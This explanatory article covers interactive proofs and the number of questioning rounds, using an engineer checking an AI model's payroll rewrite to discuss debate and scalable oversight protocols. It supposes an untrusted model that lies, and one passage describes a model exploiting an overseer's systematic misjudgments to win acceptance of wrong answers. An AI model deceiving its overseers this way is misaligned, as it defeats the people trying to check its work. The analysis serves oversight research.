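# Number of questioning rounds and the power of AI oversight protocols

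## What is a round of questioning, and what is being counted?

An AI oversight protocol is a procedure in which a person, or a weaker model that the person trusts, checks the work of a more capable but untrusted AI system. Many such protocols consist of questions and answers. Researchers have studied this kind of questioning since the 1980s in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that deals with how much time, memory or communication a problem requires. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) applied results from this field to AI oversight, but warned that the complexity arguments "are analogies only".

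Suppose an AI model gives an engineer a 40,000-line rewrite of her company's payroll program and claims that it pays every employee exactly what the old one did. She cannot read all of it, but she can ask the model questions. She could send all her questions in one list, read the answers and decide whether to accept the rewrite. Or she could ask one question at a time, use each answer to choose the next, and continue for as long as she likes. Most people would expect the second way to catch more errors, since lawyers and examiners work that way, but it also takes more time.

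### The interactive proof

In the theory, the engineer is the *verifier* and the model is the *prover*. The verifier is trusted but can compute only for polynomial time, meaning her number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. This is the usual stand-in for "feasible". The prover can compute without limit and may lie. The two exchange messages about a claim the prover makes, and then the verifier accepts or rejects it.

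Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, a textbook, call such an exchange an *interactive proof* if it meets two conditions:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, some prover can make the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, no prover, whatever its strategy, can make the verifier accept with probability above 1/3.

The two fractions are arbitrary, because repeating the protocol shrinks the error. The lecture notes *Resources in Interactive Proofs* (Vasudevan, 2021) give the example of a protocol that always accepts true claims and accepts false ones a third of the time. If the verifier runs it ten times and accepts only when every run succeeds, a false claim passes with probability at most 1 in 59,049.

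The interactive proof has two independent origins, both from 1985. As Babai and Moran (1988) describe them, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff wanted the widest class of claims that a limited verifier could check, while László Babai wanted the slightest extension of ordinary written proof that would cover certain questions about groups of matrices. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) point out in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* that the definition requires a way to convince the verifier that true claims are true, but not that false claims are false. This matters for oversight because an engineer who ends up unconvinced has not thereby learned that the rewrite is wrong.

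The verifier must also use randomness, because in the theory a follow-up question is worth asking only if the prover could not foresee it. If each of the engineer's questions followed mechanically from the answers so far, a sufficiently capable model could work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation as a single document for her to check. *Interactive Proofs and Arthur-Merlin Games* (Beame and Ré, 2004) uses this argument to show that a verifier without randomness gains nothing from any number of follow-up questions over reading one written proof.

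### Public and private coins

Arora and Barak illustrate the use of chance with a taste test. A woman claims that she can tell Coke from Pepsi. While her back is turned, the tester pours each into an unmarked cup and tosses a coin to decide which goes on the left. She then names them. They do this 50 times. If she is only guessing, the probability that she gets all 50 right is less than one in a quadrillion.

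The same trick can show that two graphs differ. A graph is a set of numbered points, some of them connected by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by writing down the renumbering. Nobody knows a short written proof that works in general for two graphs that are *not* isomorphic, but Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found an interactive one. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs, shuffles its numbering and sends the result to the prover, who must say which graph she picked. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with unlimited computing power can always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph gives no information about her choice, and the prover is right half the time.

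Both tests depend on hidden coin tosses, or *private coins*. Babai's *Arthur–Merlin protocol* uses *public coins* instead. The verifier (Arthur) sends only random bits, and the prover (Merlin) sees the result of each coin toss once Arthur has made it, but not before. The shuffling test is useless with public coins because Merlin would see which graph Arthur picked.

Keeping the coins private adds almost no power, because Goldwasser and Sipser proved that public coins can replace private ones in any interactive proof with two extra messages. For the graphs, the public-coin test relies on the number of different graphs that can be made by renumbering either input. If the inputs have *n* points and no symmetries, this collection has *n*! members when they are isomorphic and twice as many when they are not. Arthur announces a random rule that sorts graphs into bins, and names one bin. Merlin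 must produce a member of the collection that falls into that bin, along with the renumbering that shows it belongs to the collection. If there are about twice as many bins as members of the larger collection, the bounds that Arora and Barak derive let Merlin succeed at least about 3/8 of the time when the graphs are not isomorphic and at most about 1/4 of the time when they are. Arthur can therefore tell the two cases apart with a modest number of repetitions, without hiding any coins.

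This is mostly encouraging for an overseer, who needs fresh randomness but doesn't need to keep secrets from the model. However, Vasudevan notes that the conversion can make the honest prover's task much harder. Theorists can ignore this because they assume a prover with unlimited computing power, but an actual AI model has limited computing power.

### Three quantities and one convention

"How long should the questioning be?" can refer to at least three different numbers: the messages that the parties exchange, the times that the human speaks, and the amount that the human has to read or judge.

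If the engineer sends fifty spot checks in one list and the model answers them all at once, they exchange two messages, one of them hers, and she has fifty answers to judge. If she asks ten questions one at a time, they exchange twenty messages and she has ten answers to judge. Two models could also argue over the rewrite for 200 messages, one defending it and the other attacking it, until the attacker points to a single line as the error. The engineer sends no messages before her verdict, and under the right rules she may have to judge only that line.

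Theorists make the same separation. Beame and Ré improve the graph test by having the verifier send *k* shuffled graphs in a single message, which cuts a cheating prover's chance of success to 1 in 2^*k* while keeping the number of messages at two. Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002), in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, count messages separately from the bits that the prover sends; in the graph test, one bit is enough. For AI debate, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count only the bits that the judge reads and put no limit on the length of the transcript. They reason that human time is usually among the most expensive resources.

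The classical theorems about rounds concern the number of messages exchanged. Their only limit on the verifier's work is that it must be polynomial, and a polynomial amount of reading could take a person years.

From here on, a *message* (or turn) is one party's single contribution, and a *round* is a question and its answer, so two messages. Usage varies in the literature. Arora and Barak, Beame and Ré, and Vasudevan all call a single message a round; Beame and Ré warn that their rounds are "not round-trips but sending in one direction". Goldreich and colleagues use the word for a pair of messages, so the graph test has two rounds in Arora and Barak's textbook but one in Goldreich and colleagues' paper. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work, a round is one bit from each of the two debaters, with no question from the judge, so it is safer to give debate lengths in messages.

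Counting each message as a round, instead of each question and its answer, doubles the number of rounds. This doesn't affect a theorem about whether the number of rounds grows with the size of the problem. But a reader who sees that "two rounds" suffice could wrongly conclude that the overseer should ask a follow-up question, when the two rounds may be a single question and its answer.

### The classes of problems

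Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes according to what it takes to settle them. Six classes are enough to state the main results.

| Class | What belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Problems where a "yes" has a short written proof that is quick to check | Can some choice of true and false for its variables make this logical formula true? |
| coNP | Problems where a "no" has such a proof | Is this formula false for every choice? |
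| Polynomial hierarchy | Problems with a fixed number of alternating "there exists" and "for all" choices before a quick check | Is there a smaller circuit that gives the same output as this one for all inputs? |
| AM | Problems that one random question and one answer can settle | Are these two graphs non-isomorphic? |
| IP | Problems that polynomially many rounds with one prover can settle | Do exactly *k* choices make this formula true? |
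| PSPACE | Problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input length, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win in this board game, if play ends after polynomially many moves? |

Their known relations fit on two lines:

NP ⊆ AM ⊆ polynomial hierarchy ⊆ PSPACE = IP

coNP ⊆ polynomial hierarchy

Babai and Moran proved that questioning one prover for any constant number of rounds, one that does not grow with the input size, can settle no more problems than a single random question and answer. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the input size, questioning one prover can settle every problem in PSPACE, a result that Goldreich and colleagues credit to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir.

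The second fact came as a surprise. As late as 1988, Babai and Moran wrote that every natural problem known to have a long Arthur–Merlin protocol also had a protocol with one question and one answer.

The gap between the two facts is a conjecture, because nobody has proved that AM is smaller than PSPACE. Babai and Moran remarked that no such proof is possible until theorists can separate PSPACE from P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a prover, which they still cannot do. There is good indirect evidence for the gap, though. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos showed that if a single round could settle all of coNP, the polynomial hierarchy would shrink to its second level, which few theorists expect.

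### Oracles, and results that survive them

Every example in the table has a precise definition that both parties can inspect, but much of what an overseer wants to know has no such definition. For instance, deciding whether the payroll program treats an unusual case as the employment contract intends requires judgment, and the engineer cannot give the model a formula for her judgment.

Theorists represent such a thing as an *oracle*, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer in one step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) both model human judgment as a *human-judgment oracle* that any party may consult. Each call stands for one question put to a person, and both papers look for protocols that settle many kinds of problem with few calls. The number of calls is a more exact version of the third quantity above,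 the amount that the human must judge.

A theorem *relativizes* if it stays true whenever all parties get access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Babai and Moran observe that their proof that constant rounds collapse into one works under any oracle, so that result relativizes. The equality of IP and PSPACE does not relativize, as *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) recalls. Its proof has to break the computation down as a formula, and a black box has no formula to break down. Fortnow and Sipser constructed an oracle under which polynomially many rounds do not even cover coNP.

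This is a problem for oversight because the theorem that limits short questioning carries over to human judgment, but the one that makes long questioning powerful does not carry over by itself. A cleverer protocol cannot fix this in every case. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proofs relativize for all computations. The intuition is that if the final answer depends on thousands of separate human judgments, and getting any one of them wrong would flip it, the verifier has to check them all, so the prover saves her no work.

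## Why do a few extra rounds with one model add no power in theory?

Babai proved in 1985 that any constant number of rounds can be reduced to one, and Babai and Moran later published the full argument with a stronger theorem. The proof shows how to turn a conversation with follow-up questions into one long list of questions, so we can calculate how long the list would be.

### Asking before the model commits itself

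Suppose the model that rewrote the payroll program first states a rule for how the new program calculates overtime. The engineer then picks an employee at random, and the model shows that under this rule the employee gets the same pay as before. This takes three messages, in the order Merlin, Arthur, Merlin. If the engineer picked the employee before hearing the rule, the model could send the rule and the answer together, and two messages would be enough.

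But the model could then use the employee's identity to invent a rule that works only for her. To prevent this, the engineer picks many employees at once and demands a single rule that works for all of them.

How many employees does she need? Suppose the rule takes up 100 bits. Suppose also that if the model's claim is false, any rule it could state breaks down for at least half of the employees. A given rule then survives one random employee with probability at most 1/2, and 120 independently chosen employees with probability at most 2^-120. There are 2^100 possible rules. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, which mathematicians call the *union bound*. So the probability that any rule at all survives is at most

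2^100 × 2^-120 = 2^-20,

or about one in a million. If no rule survives, it makes no difference that the model saw the list of employees before choosing one.

If the engineer had heard the rule first, 20 questions would have given her the same protection. She needs the other 100, one for each bit of the opening message, because she asks first. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters. If the model opened with a page of 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, she would need 24,020 questions.

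Beame and Phelps-Goodman (2004), in *Arthur-Merlin Games*, a set of lecture notes, reduce the swap to one inequality. Let *Y* be the set of possible openings, and let *H*(*y*, *r*) be the probability that Merlin goes on to win after opening *y* and question *r*. Then

average over *r* of [max over *y* of *H*(*y*, *r*)] ≤ |*Y*| × max over *y* of [average over *r* of *H*(*y*, *r*)].

The left side is Merlin's chance of winning when Arthur asks first. The right side is his chance when he has to open first, multiplied by |*Y*|, the number of openings. The inequality holds because, for any given question, the best opening scores no more than all the openings added together. The average of this sum over all questions equals the sum of the openings' average scores. That sum has |*Y*| terms, so it is at most |*Y*| times the largest one. Seeing the question in advance can therefore multiply a cheating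 Merlin's chances by at most |*Y*|, and Arthur offsets this by first reducing the error below 1/|*Y*|.

The payroll example assumed that a true claim always survives, so the engineer could reject at the first failure. If an honest prover sometimes fails too, she has to go by the majority of the answers, which takes more questions. Beame and Phelps-Goodman start from a protocol that errs at most one time in eight, on true and false claims alike, and use 2 log₂|*Y*| + 4 repetitions. For a 100-bit opening that is 204 questions, and the error on false claims is still as high as 1/4. A protocol that starts with an error of 1/3 first needs extra copies to get down to 1/8, about 36 by the bound Babai and Moran prove.

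### From one swap to the collapse

The swap also works in the middle of a longer conversation. Two full rounds go Arthur, Merlin, Arthur, Merlin. Swapping the two middle messages gives Arthur, Arthur, Merlin, Merlin. Consecutive messages from the same party count as one longer message, which leaves a single question and answer.

Arthur can ask a follow-up before hearing the answer it follows because his questions are only random bits, whose meaning depends on what Merlin says. In the same way, an engineer can ask for "item 17,204 of whatever list you are about to give me" without having seen the list.

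Any constant number of messages can be reduced to two in this way. Babai and Moran write AM(*t*) for the problems that *t* messages can settle when Arthur speaks first, and they show that AM(*t* + 1) = AM(*t*) for every *t* of at least 2. They also show that letting Merlin speak first adds no power. However, a two-message protocol in which Arthur speaks first probably can't always be converted into one in which Merlin does. They cite an oracle by Santha under which Arthur–Merlin protocols settle problems that Merlin–Arthur protocols cannot.

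Babai and Moran point out that a single round also has a practical advantage. If everyone trusts a published random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter, it can replace Arthur's question, and people who were not present can then check Merlin's recorded reply. This no longer works if Arthur has to speak after Merlin has made a move. In an audit of an AI model, a later reviewer could recheck the answers without questioning the model again, provided that the random string was drawn after the model had fixed its claim.

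### Why the number of swaps must stay constant

Each swap makes Merlin's messages longer, and longer messages mean the next swap needs more repetitions. Suppose the payroll conversation has several follow-ups and every answer is 100 bits long. After the first swap, Merlin's reply contains the opening and 120 answers, or 12,100 bits. To ask the next question before this reply, the engineer needs 12,120 repetitions to bring that stage's error down to 2^-20. Each repetition must include a follow-up to each of the 120 answers.

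| Swap | Bits in Merlin's preceding message | Repetitions needed | Questions at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Second | 12,100 | 12,120 | 1,454,400 |
| Third | 145,452,100 | 145,452,120 | about 212 trillion |

These figures rest on four assumptions. The first two are that true claims always pass and that each question is an independent random draw. The third is that, whatever Merlin has said so far to support a false claim, the next question leaves him no truthful way to defend it at least half the time. The fourth is that the engineer applies the swap mechanically, treating Merlin's whole message as one opening.

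She could cut the second stage here from 1.45 million questions to 26,400. Whether a follow-up exposes a lie depends only on the opening and the one answer it follows up, which total 200 bits, so 220 follow-ups would be enough for each of the 120 answers. The third stage would still take about 8.4 million questions.

Under either count, every swap multiplies the total by a factor that itself grows. For a fixed number of swaps, the total is still polynomial in the length of the input. If the number of swaps grows with the input, the total outgrows every polynomial and Arthur can no longer read the answers. The theorem therefore covers any fixed number of rounds, such as three or three hundred, but not a number that grows with the input.

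### Halving a long conversation

Babai and Moran's stronger result, the *speedup theorem*, does cover conversations whose number of rounds grows with the input. They proved that AM(2*t*) = AM(*t*) for any *t* of at least 2, including a *t* that grows polynomially. The proof needed a way to make many swaps without the added work growing too large.

They cut the conversation into segments of four messages (Arthur, Merlin, Arthur, Merlin) and rearrange the last three messages of each segment as follows:

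1. Arthur sends many random questions at once, as though he and Merlin were playing the same game on many boards.
2. Merlin makes one opening move, the same on every board, and answers the question on each board.
3. Arthur picks one board at random. The conversation continues from there, and the parties drop all the other boards.

The third step limits the work, since each segment begins with a single board again. It is safe because, by the union bound, Merlin is very unlikely to find an opening that improves his position much on more than a small fraction of the boards. He therefore probably gained little on a randomly chosen board. If the original conversation has *t* messages, the choice of board raises a cheating Merlin's chances more than 12*t*-fold with probability about 1/(2*t*). He can still gain a little in every segment, so Arthur first repeats the original game until the error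 is small enough to stay acceptable after all of these gains.

The rearranged segments are in the order Arthur, Arthur, Merlin, Arthur. Merging consecutive messages from the same player leaves about half the original number. When Merlin replies only once, this method can leave Arthur with a last move after that reply, which needs separate treatment. That move only picks one board from a list of polynomial length, so Arthur can evaluate every board himself and take the majority.

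Even for short conversations, the proof uses many boards: 4*st*, where *s* is the total number of bits in the conversation. Eight messages of 100 bits each would take 25,600 boards per segment, and the preliminary error reduction increases *s* further.

Each halving enlarges the messages polynomially, so Arthur can use only a fixed number of halvings. A protocol that takes *n* messages on inputs of length *n* can shrink to *n*/2 messages, or to *n*/1,024. Reaching a constant would take about log *n* halvings, and by then the messages would be too long for him to read. No proof that relativizes can get around this limit. Babai and Moran cite an oracle by Aiello, Goldwasser and Håstad relative to which the number of messages cannot, in general, be cut by more than a constant factor.

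### Why secret questions don't rescue the follow-up

Arthur's questions have been public so far, but a few extra rounds add no power even when the model can't tell what the engineer is testing for, as in the test with shuffled graphs. Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem makes the coins public by adding only two messages, and the speedup theorem then removes those messages.

Their method generalizes the public-coin test for graphs. *On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins* (Goldreich and Leshkowitz, 2019) explains that the method changes what Merlin has to prove. In the original protocol, he has to convince a verifier who has made one secret sequence of coin tosses, while in the new one he has to show that most of the sequences she could have tossed would lead her to accept.

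Merlin proves this one round at a time. The verifier's possible questions arise from different numbers of coin sequences, so Merlin groups the questions by how many accepting sequences lead to each and announces the size of every group. Arthur checks that the numbers add up to Merlin's claim and selects the group with the most sequences. They then draw a random question from it, using a bin test like the one for graphs. Merlin answers the question and makes a new, smaller claim about how many sequences are still possible. At the end, one sequence is left, and Arthur checks directly that the original verifier would have accepted with it.

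Arthur examines only one group per round, so Merlin can exaggerate the size of all the others. If the verifier tosses *n* coins, Merlin can overstate his total by a factor of roughly *n* in each round. To tolerate this over *r* rounds, the original protocol must start with about *n*^*r* times as many accepting sequences for true claims as for false ones. With 1,000 coins and three rounds, that ratio is about a billion. Arthur achieves it by running many copies of the protocol in parallel, which lengthens the messages but adds no rounds. Goldreich and Leshkowitz reduced the loss in this ratio to a constant factor per round by having Arthur choose a group at random, with larger groups more likely. They also showed that their method cannot avoid a constant-factor loss.

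With either method, the public version settles the same problems as the secret one, so adding a few secret follow-ups does not let an overseer settle new kinds of problems.

### What the honest model has to do

The swap adds little work for an honest Merlin. He can send the same opening message he would have sent without seeing the questions early, then answer each question separately, so his work grows only in proportion to the number of questions.

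Removing secrecy makes the prover's job much harder. To state the group sizes truthfully, he has to count coin sequences, of which there are 2^*n*. Vadhan (2000), in *On Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity*, proved that any transformation must increase the prover's burden if it uses the original prover and verifier only as *black boxes*, meaning that it can run them but not look inside them.

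Arnon and Rothblum (2021) point out in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* that this result assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. The proof also relies on one specially built protocol, which Arnon and Rothblum call "arguably contrived", so it does not show that natural protocols are hard to convert. The result also applies only when the new parties cannot look at the claim they are discussing. Hada obtained a similar result without that restriction in *A Note on Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity*, but needed a non-standard assumption.

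Vadhan's theorem is about hidden coins, so it does not show that removing rounds is hard for the prover, but it is indirectly relevant. Goldreich and Leshkowitz write that there is no known direct proof of the speedup theorem for protocols with hidden coins. The only known proof makes the coins public first, and that step can require more computation than an honest prover can do.

The protocols most relevant to an AI model are those in which the honest prover also runs in polynomial time. Arnon and Rothblum extended the impossibility result to these protocols, again assuming one-way functions exist. But they also showed that if someone can efficiently estimate how many coin sequences fit an unfinished conversation, there is a public-coin version with an efficient prover, though it takes more rounds. An overseer may therefore have a good reason to keep her questions secret, since secrecy can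 let an honest model of limited ability prove something it otherwise could not.

The payroll count has a similar problem because it relies on true claims always passing. Fürer and colleagues found a way to give any interactive proof this property, but their method requires extra work from the prover, and Vadhan argues that this work is also necessary.

### Does the collapse apply to human overseers?

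If an engineer can check a type of claim by questioning one model for a fixed number of rounds, then the engineer could also check it with a single list of random questions. In theory, then, three rounds with one model don't let the engineer check any type of claim that one round can't, so the case for follow-ups has to rest on how much work they save.

Extra rounds can greatly reduce the number of questions needed in practice. Take the payroll conversation with an opening, a question and one follow-up, under the same assumptions as before. A false claim gets through the whole conversation with probability at most 3/4. If the engineer holds 49 separate conversations, she asks 98 questions and brings the error below one in a million. The collapsed version takes at least 26,520 questions with the more careful count, and about 1.45 million with the mechanical one. A computer could handle either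 number if checking an answer only meant comparing two pay slips. But if each answer required a minute of human judgment, 1.45 million of them would take one person about twelve working years. Theorists still treat 98 and 1.45 million as equivalent here because both counts grow polynomially.

The theorem also doesn't apply to any single review. "Constant" describes how the number of rounds changes as inputs grow without limit. One 40,000-line program is a single input, so the term has no meaning for the six rounds an engineer used to review it.

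The assumption that each question exposes a false claim half the time is also generous. Suppose the rewrite underpays only one employee in a thousand, and the model's opening is again 100 bits. The engineer would need about 83,000 random picks instead of 120. Most companies have fewer employees than that, so she would do better to check every employee.

The most serious obstacle is that the proof requires errors to be independent. This independence comes from Arthur's coins and a referee who applies a fixed rule without error, so the proof holds even if the model coordinates all its answers. Babai and Moran acknowledge that one can question whether any random choices are truly independent, but they set the problem aside. Imperfect coins may not be a large problem, since they cite work showing that slightly biased sources of randomness are good enough for ordinary randomized computation, and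 they expect this to extend to Arthur–Merlin protocols.

No comparable result covers an imperfect judge. If the engineer makes random slips, repetition helps, because she is unlikely to slip in the same direction on most of 120 answers. But if she misunderstands how the employment contract treats night shifts, she will approve the same wrong calculation 120 times. If there is a 5% chance that she has a misunderstanding which makes every wrong answer look right to her, her chance of error never falls below 5%, however many questions she asks.

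A 5% error might be tolerable for ordinary questioning, but the swap needs an error smaller than one divided by the number of possible openings. 5% is small enough only if there are fewer than twenty openings, which limits the opening message to about four bits. With more openings, asking first might still be safe in her case, since one misunderstanding could account for all the failures, but the union bound no longer proves it.

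Treating the engineer as an oracle does not solve this. The collapse theorem holds under every oracle, including one that gives her mistaken answers. But her judgments then define which claims count as true, so the protocol cannot correct her mistakes. A model that has learned which wrong answers she accepts can get her to accept them whether the protocol has one round or fifty.

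## What do many rounds with one model make possible?

A fixed number of follow-up questions adds no power in theory, but a number that grows with the size of the problem can add a lot. Theorists discovered this in 1989 through a protocol called *sum-check*, which lets a verifier confirm the total of an extremely long sum by asking the prover about one variable at a time.

The payroll engineer can use such sums because claiming that something never happens is the same as claiming that its count is zero. Suppose she writes a logical formula that is true of an employee record exactly when the old and new programs compute different pay for it. If the model is right that the programs always agree, zero records satisfy the formula. This is a coNP claim, since a single bad record would refute it. Sum-check can confirm a count of zero as easily as any other.

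### Turning a formula into a polynomial

The formula *x*₁ AND (*x*₂ OR *x*₃) has three variables, so there are eight ways to assign them true or false. Three of these assignments satisfy the formula, because *x*₁ must be true along with at least one of the other two. Eight cases are easy to check by hand, but 300 variables have about 2 × 10^90 possible assignments, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

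The protocol begins by replacing logic with arithmetic, writing 1 for true and 0 for false. *Lecture Notes 22*, a set of course notes on this theorem, gives the rules:

- NOT *x* becomes 1 − *x*
- *x* AND *y* becomes *xy*
- *x* OR *y* becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)

The example then becomes the polynomial

*F*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = *x*₁(*x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₂*x*₃).

*F* equals 1 on the three satisfying assignments and 0 on the other five, so adding up its eight values gives the count.

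Both parties calculate modulo 101, using only the numbers from 0 to 100 and starting again at 0 after 100. The modulus must be prime, and it must be larger than the largest possible count so that different counts stay different.

The polynomial also has a value at points such as *x*₁ = 17, where the variable is neither true nor false. The verifier uses these points to catch lies, because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. For example, two different straight lines cross at most once. If the prover sends the wrong line, its value is wrong for at least 100 of the 101 numbers the verifier might pick.

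### Catching a false count

The verifier first asks for the polynomial *g*₁(*t*), the sum of *F* over all 0/1 values of the other two variables when *x*₁ equals *t*. The correct answer is 3*t*. Its values at 0 and 1 are 0 and 3, which add up to the true count.

Now suppose the prover claims that the count is 4. He cannot send 3*t*, because the verifier would see that 0 + 3 is not 4 and reject. He has to send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add to 4, such as 4*t*. She picks a random number, say 17, and substitutes it for *x*₁. His line commits him to a total of 4 × 17 = 68 for the remaining two variables, but the true total is 3 × 17 = 51, so he now has to defend a false claim about two variables instead of three.

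The same thing happens in each round:

| Round | Total he has to defend | True total | True polynomial | Polynomial he sends | Her random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3*t* | 4*t* | 17 |
| 2 | 68 | 51 | 17*t* + 17 | 34*t* + 17 | 60 |
| 3 | 37 | 27 | 7*t* + 10 | 17*t* + 10 | 5 |

After the third round there are no variables left. His last polynomial commits him to the value 17 × 5 + 10 = 95. She calculates *F*(17, 60, 5) herself, gets 45 and rejects.

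He escapes detection only if she picks the point where his false line crosses the true one. All three of his lines in the table cross the true line at 0. If she had picked 0 in the first round, he would have had to defend a total of 0, which is correct, and he could have told the truth from then on. Her chance of picking the crossing point is 1 in 101 in each round, so his chance of escaping is at most 3 in 101 overall. *Lecture Notes 22* gives the general bound as *dn*/*p*, where *n* is the number of variables, *d* the degree and *p* the prime. With 300 variables, degree 3 and a prime above 2^300, a false count passes with probability below 10^-87. A prover who tells the truth always passes.

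The verifier does little work herself. She adds two values in each round and evaluates *F* once at the end. Each round removes one variable, so a formula with more variables needs more rounds. If we count her request for a proof as the first question, three variables take three rounds and 300 variables take 300.

### Why each question has to wait

The protocol works only if the prover commits to a polynomial before he learns the random number. If he knew in advance that she would pick 17, he could send 55*t* + 25. Its values at 0 and 1 are 25 and 80, which add up to 105, or 4 modulo 101, so it would pass her check. At 17 its value is 960, or 51 modulo 101, which is the true total. He could then answer every later question honestly, and she would be certain to accept a count of 4.

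She could protect herself by asking about several points at once, as in the swap that collapses a fixed number of rounds. There are only 101² possible lines, and a wrong one matches the truth at five random points with probability at most 101^-5. By the union bound, if she asks five questions in advance, the chance that he can find a false line that passes is about one in a million. So for three variables, she can replace the follow-ups with a few extra questions.

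With 300 variables, the verifier can't practically replace the long conversation with a single question. Selman and Sengupta (2004), in *Polylogarithmic-round Interactive Proofs for coNP Collapse the Exponential Hierarchy*, calculated that if the conversation has *m* messages of at most *l* bits each, the single question needs about *l*^(*m*−1) random bits, times a factor that depends on *m*. With 300 variables of degree 3, the parties exchange 599 messages of up to about 1,200 bits, so the number of random bits would have more than 1,800 digits.

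The verifier has to wait only because the prover can adapt his answers to what he hears. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) describes how he could instead commit to all his answers at once. If a reasonably small circuit could do the honest prover's calculations, he could send her the circuit as his only message, and she could run all her questions through it on her own. Few theorists expect such circuits to exist for counting problems in general.

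An AI model, however, is always a program of limited size. If the engineer has a frozen copy whose answers depend only on what she types, its answer to every possible question is fixed before she chooses one. She would still go through the questions in order, but as part of her own computation. This helps only if the model can play the honest prover and she can trust the machine that runs the copy.

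The verifier could also question several provers separately. Lund and colleagues cite a proof by Cai, Condon and Lipton that a fixed number of rounds is enough for all of PSPACE if the provers cannot communicate or overhear each other's questions.

### From counting to all of PSPACE

Lund and colleagues first used the method on the *permanent* of a matrix. If every entry is 0 or 1, the permanent counts the ways to pair *N* workers with *N* jobs they can do. Babai and Fortnow, and also Shamir, then adapted the method to formulas. Toda proved that anyone who can compute such counts can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, so all of those problems have interactive proofs too.

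Lund and colleagues had this result on 13 December 1989, according to *Lecture Notes 22*. Shamir had extended it to all of PSPACE by 26 December, and he published the extension in *IP = PSPACE* (1992).

The hardest PSPACE problems look like games, with statements of the form "for every value of *x*₁ there is a value of *x*₂ such that for every value of *x*₃ ...", followed by a formula. *Lecture Notes 22* turns "there exists" into a sum, as before, and "for all" into a product. The statement is true exactly when the final result is not zero. In a product round, the verifier multiplies the prover's two values instead of adding them.

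But multiplying two polynomials adds their degrees, so each "for all" can double the degree. After 150 of them, the degree could exceed 2^150, and the prover could never finish sending the coefficients.

The degree can be reduced because the original statement depends only on the values at 0 and 1, where *x*² equals *x*. For example, *x*³ + 2*x*² can be replaced with 3*x*, which has the same values at both points. Shamir kept the degree low by adding dummy variables. Shen later introduced an operator that makes this replacement for one variable at a time, and *Lecture Notes 22* follows his version.

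The verifier must check that the prover replaced the polynomial correctly, so each use of the operator needs its own round. The prover sends the polynomial as it was before the replacement. The verifier checks that the straight line through its values at 0 and 1 matches the prover's current claim, then picks a new random number for that variable.

Each use of the operator adds a round, and the notes apply it once after the first variable, twice after the second, and so on. For 300 variables, that makes 45,150 rounds for the operator and 300 for the variables themselves, or 45,450 in all. The total grows roughly as half the square of the number of variables, so it is still polynomial.

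An interactive proof with polynomially many rounds cannot decide any problem outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can calculate the best possible prover's chance of success. It explores the tree of all possible conversations, averaging over the verifier's messages and taking the maximum over the prover's. The tree is exponentially large, but the computer explores one branch at a time and only has to store the current one.

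### Fewer rounds, longer messages

Some of these rounds are easy to eliminate. In the original protocol for the permanent, the verifier breaks the claim about an *N* × *N* matrix into claims about *N* smaller matrices. She then merges these claims two at a time, using a random point on the line through each pair of matrices. By Lund and colleagues' count, this takes 209 rounds for a 20 × 20 matrix.

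Babai suggested using a curve that passes through all the smaller matrices at once, which cuts the total to 38 rounds. The combined length of the messages barely grows. In the first series of merges, the prover originally sends 19 polynomials with 20 coefficients each, or 380 numbers. With Babai's curve, the prover sends a single polynomial with at most 381 coefficients.

Sum-check offers a less favorable trade. Instead of handling one variable per round, the verifier can ask for a polynomial in *b* variables and then pick *b* random numbers together. This takes *n*/*b* rounds. But a polynomial in *b* variables with degree up to *d* in each has (*d* + 1)^*b* coefficients, because each variable can appear with any power from 0 to *d*. For 300 variables and degree 3, with about 38 bytes per coefficient:

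| Variables per round | Rounds | Coefficients per message | Size of one message | Total sent by the prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 4 | 150 bytes | 45 kilobytes |
| 5 | 60 | 1,024 | 39 kilobytes | 2.3 megabytes |
| 10 | 30 | 1,048,576 | 39 megabytes | 1.2 gigabytes |

An ordinary computer can handle 30 rounds with messages of 39 megabytes each. Halving the number of rounds again, to 15, would require about 41 terabytes per message, and a single round would require 4^300 coefficients.

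For messages to stay polynomial in length, *b* can grow only about as fast as log *n*. The number of rounds then falls to roughly *n*/log *n*. This is a little better than the speedup theorem, which can only divide the number of rounds by a constant, but the number of rounds still grows with *n*.

### What the honest prover has to compute

The verifier has little work to do because the prover does an enormous amount of computation. To send the correct first polynomial for a formula with 300 variables, the prover has to add up 2^299 terms for each value of *x*₁. No AI model could do this in general, so sum-check is practical only when the sum is small enough, or regular enough, for the prover to calculate.

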